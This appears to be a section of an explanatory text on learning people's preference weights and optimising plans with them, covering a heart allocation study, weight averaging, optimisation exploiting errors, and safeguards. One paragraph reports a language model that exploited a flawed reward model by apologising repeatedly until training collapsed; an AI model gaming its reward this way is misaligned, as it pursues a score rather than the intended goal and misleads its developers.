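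### The heart allocation study

Zilberstein and colleagues tested their learned weights on real people and then used them to optimise a policy. The 26 people who finished answered 39.8 queries on average, and each then compared ten more random pairs of outcomes. The table shows how often the learned weights correctly predicted these later choices. A prediction counted as correct if the chosen option scored higher than the other under the learned weights, or lower by no more than the tolerance.

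| Tolerance | All answers | Without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

With no tolerance, an answer of "too close to call" counts as an error unless the two utilities are exactly equal, so the 80.0% is fairer than the 75.8%. The 91.2% is harder to interpret, because a tolerance raises the score of any predictor. If half the test pairs have a predicted gap below 0.1, coin flips would score 75%. The study reports no repeated pairs, so we can't tell how close the weights came to the best possible score. The standard deviation between people's scores was 16.3 points, but with ten questions each, chance alone would produce about 13.

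Thirteen participants, half the total, had explained some of their answers in writing. The linear weights predicted 82.3% of these people's 130 test answers. Three language models that read the earlier answers and explanations predicted between 64.6% and 73.1%, or between 72.3% and 79.2% when they were also given the linear weights. The best of these results was only four answers behind the linear weights, so the study doesn't rule out that a better prompt or a newer model would do better than the linear weights. It does show that using the explanations wasn't an easy way to improve on them.

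The researchers excluded the 22 people who quit, 46% of those who started. If people quit because they found the trade-offs difficult or objected to them, the reported accuracy is too high for the whole group and the average weights leave out their views. The participants came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 who finished had doctorates. Patients, donors' families and transplant surgeons might weigh the outcomes differently.

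Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 weight vectors to optimise a policy. They used hindsight to calculate the best allocations for January to March 2019, then trained a neural network to imitate those allocations without hindsight. They tested the policy in a simulator on the donors and patients of the following nine months. The table compares it with the current policy and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years.

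| Feature | Spread of weights (standard deviation) | Current policy | Most life years | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.17 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.20 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within one year | 0.09 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.08 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
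| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 0.16 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per donor heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Utility under the average weights | – | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

The optimised policy beats the current one on every feature except distance. Almost anyone who accepts the simulator's figures should therefore prefer it, even if the learned weights are quite inaccurate.

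The weights matter much more in the comparison with the simple rule, which achieves 92% of the improvement in utility without asking anyone any questions. The optimised policy adds 0.011 in utility, mainly by giving more transplants to the two disadvantaged groups. This gain is about a ninth of the largest tolerance in the accuracy test, so an accuracy of 91.2% at that tolerance is little evidence of whether the weights can distinguish these two policies.

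The earlier comparison with perfect foresight, in which the optimised policy reached 95% of the attainable utility and the current policy 66%, also depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 0.04 to every utility would raise the current policy's figure to 69% without changing anyone's preferences or the differences in utility.

### What averaging does to personal weights

If everyone's utility is linear, a policy's utility under the average weights equals its average utility across participants. Choosing the policy with the highest utility under the average weights therefore maximises total utility, provided that everyone's utilities are on a common scale.

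A person's answers don't determine the scale of their weights, and the choice of scale affects the average across people. Suppose one person has weights (1, 0) and another has (0.5, 0.5). If both vectors sum to one, the average is (0.75, 0.25), and the first feature counts three times as much as the second. If we instead rescale both vectors to length one, the second vector becomes (0.71, 0.71), and the first feature counts only 2.4 times as much. The second convention gives more influence to people who spread their weight over many features.

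An average can also be far from most people's weights. In the heart study, people's weights on hard-to-match patients have a standard deviation larger than their average. Weights can't be negative, so most people must be below the average and a few far above it. A policy based on the average may suit those few poorly, even if the learner estimated each of their weights perfectly.

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer and Heidari (2023) found that when a population has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights, averaging the weights lets the minority win a smaller fraction of disputed cases than its share of the population. The shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. For example, suppose 70% of people care only about the first of two features and 30% only about the second. The average weights are (0.7, 0.3), and if the disputed trade-offs are spread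 evenly over all angles, the minority gets its way in 26% of them. If people misstate their preferences strategically, the majority wins every dispute whenever their reports reach an equilibrium.

An average of people's weights is also hard to test against real data. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) averaged the weights of 1.3 million people who had judged dilemmas for self-driving cars. The paper points out that nobody knows which option all those people would have chosen together, so there was no correct answer to check the average against. A researcher can at least calculate how much each participant loses, under their own weights, when the planner uses the average. Reporting the largest of these losses would show which participants the average serves worst.

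### Why optimisation exposes errors

Weights can pass a test on held-out comparisons but fail as soon as a planner uses them. Suppose a dispatcher would accept ten extra minutes of driving to save a litre of fuel, but the learner estimates five. The two routes in each query differed by at most one litre, so the error changed the estimated difference in utility between them by at most five minutes. The table compares two new routes with the dispatcher's usual one, with utility measured in minutes.

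| Route | Time saved | Extra fuel | Learned utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to those in the queries | 12 minutes | 1 litre | +7 | +2 |
| Found by the planner | 60 minutes | 10 litres | +10 | −40 |

The learned weights correctly rank the first route above the usual one, but the planner picks the second route, which the dispatcher would hate. The error per litre is the same in both rows, but the second route multiplies it by ten. The planner finds this route because the fuel weight is too low. A search for the highest learned utility favours plans that use a lot of whatever the learner undervalues.

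The more plans a planner searches, the more it tends to overestimate the one it picks, even if the errors are random. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good and the estimated utility of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The plan with the highest estimate will look about 0.16 better than it is. With only ten plans, it will look about 0.08 better. Under linear utility, the errors are not independent because all plans share the same few weights, so the effect is usually smaller.

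Developers of language models have the same problem with learned reward models. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model kept apologising, which raised its score, and the training collapsed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) measures such failures by the gap between the training reward model's score and a separate reference model's score.

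A planner can exploit errors in the estimated outcomes as well as errors in the weights. The heart simulator has to estimate how many life years a transplant would have added, and the optimised policy also chooses patients partly by their predicted life years. Such a policy will tend to pick patients whose benefit is overestimated, which may explain some of the apparent rise from 4.5 to 10 life years per donor.

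### Safeguards

The most useful safeguard is to show the person what the planner has chosen. If the dispatcher prefers the usual route to the planner's, that choice implies that a litre of fuel is worth more than six minutes. The learner can then correct the weight, and the planner can search again. This repeats until the dispatcher accepts the planner's route, so the questions focus on the plans where errors matter most.

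*CriticHack* (2026) gives similar advice for robots, after a reward model's scores reflected the task but not which object the instruction named. The paper recommends testing a reward on the behaviour of the policy it will train, including plausible failures such as doing the right thing to the wrong object. It also recommends tracking results with a measurement that doesn't depend on the reward. For the dispatcher, that could be late deliveries or complaints from drivers.

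A planner can also avoid plans that differ too much from those the person compared. If it may use at most one extra litre, the error in the example can't exceed five minutes. A less rigid method is to rank plans by a low estimate of their utility, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar penalty on unreliable estimates for reward models. Either method can exclude a better plan. Limiting each feature separately isn't enough, because a plan can combine familiar values in a way the person has never seen.

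Finally, the person can inspect and edit the weights. An exchange rate, such as "one litre is worth five minutes", is easier to judge than a list of numbers that sum to one. After an edit, the program should show which earlier answers the new weights contradict and how the plan changes.

Edited weights need testing too, because people can misjudge the effect of the trade-offs they set. In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, physicians adjusted the trade-offs in radiotherapy plans and later compared their plans with ordinary clinical plans in a blind review. For 12 brain tumour cases, they preferred the clinical plan six times and their own three times. For ten prostate cases, the physician who had adjusted the plans preferred the clinical plan six times and the adjusted plan twice, while an uninvolved physician slightly favoured the adjusted plans.

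### Preferred plans and helpful plans

All of these tests except independent measurement use the person's preferences as the standard. If the person prefers plans that don't work well for them, the weights can pass all the others and still lead to bad plans.

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people recognise the plans that help them. They used four language models to write two step-by-step plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. The study had 126 participants. For each question, they first said which plan they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly. They then received one of the two at random, with a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia, and had three minutes to answer.

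The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan. They rated each plan by how often people answered correctly on the first try and how long they took. To avoid rating a plan highly just because skilled people had received it, they used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's skill and each question's difficulty together.

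The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. Six reward models did little better, at 51 to 60%. People's preferences were easier to predict from superficial features. They liked plans with fewer steps and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question, but these features mostly didn't predict which plan helped.

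One question was about the country of origin of the sport played by the Auckland Aces. People preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but for one of them the search led to an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it answered correctly. A failed search like this is hard to foresee by reading the plans.

The figures of 52.0% and 55.7% probably understate how well people choose. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the researchers must sometimes have labelled the wrong plan as more helpful, which pulls the agreement towards 50%. But people were also about equally accurate and fast whether they had received the plan they preferred or the other one, and this result does not depend on those labels. It also makes it unlikely that people differed in which plan helped them and each chose well for themselves.

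The study covers only questions with a correct answer, and people judged plans they hadn't tried. Someone who has driven two routes for a month knows more about them than someone who has read two descriptions. Some plans also have no measure of success separate from the person's preference. If a traveller wants a scenic route because they enjoy it, their preference is the right standard.

For other plans, a person's choice depends on both what they value and what they predict will work. If people choose short plans because they expect them to be quicker, the learner gives brevity a positive weight, and a planner that uses this weight will produce plans that are short but no more helpful. More comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate of the weight more precise without correcting it. This is another reason to describe plans by their outcomes, as the heart study did, or at least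 to ask for comparisons after people have tried the plans.
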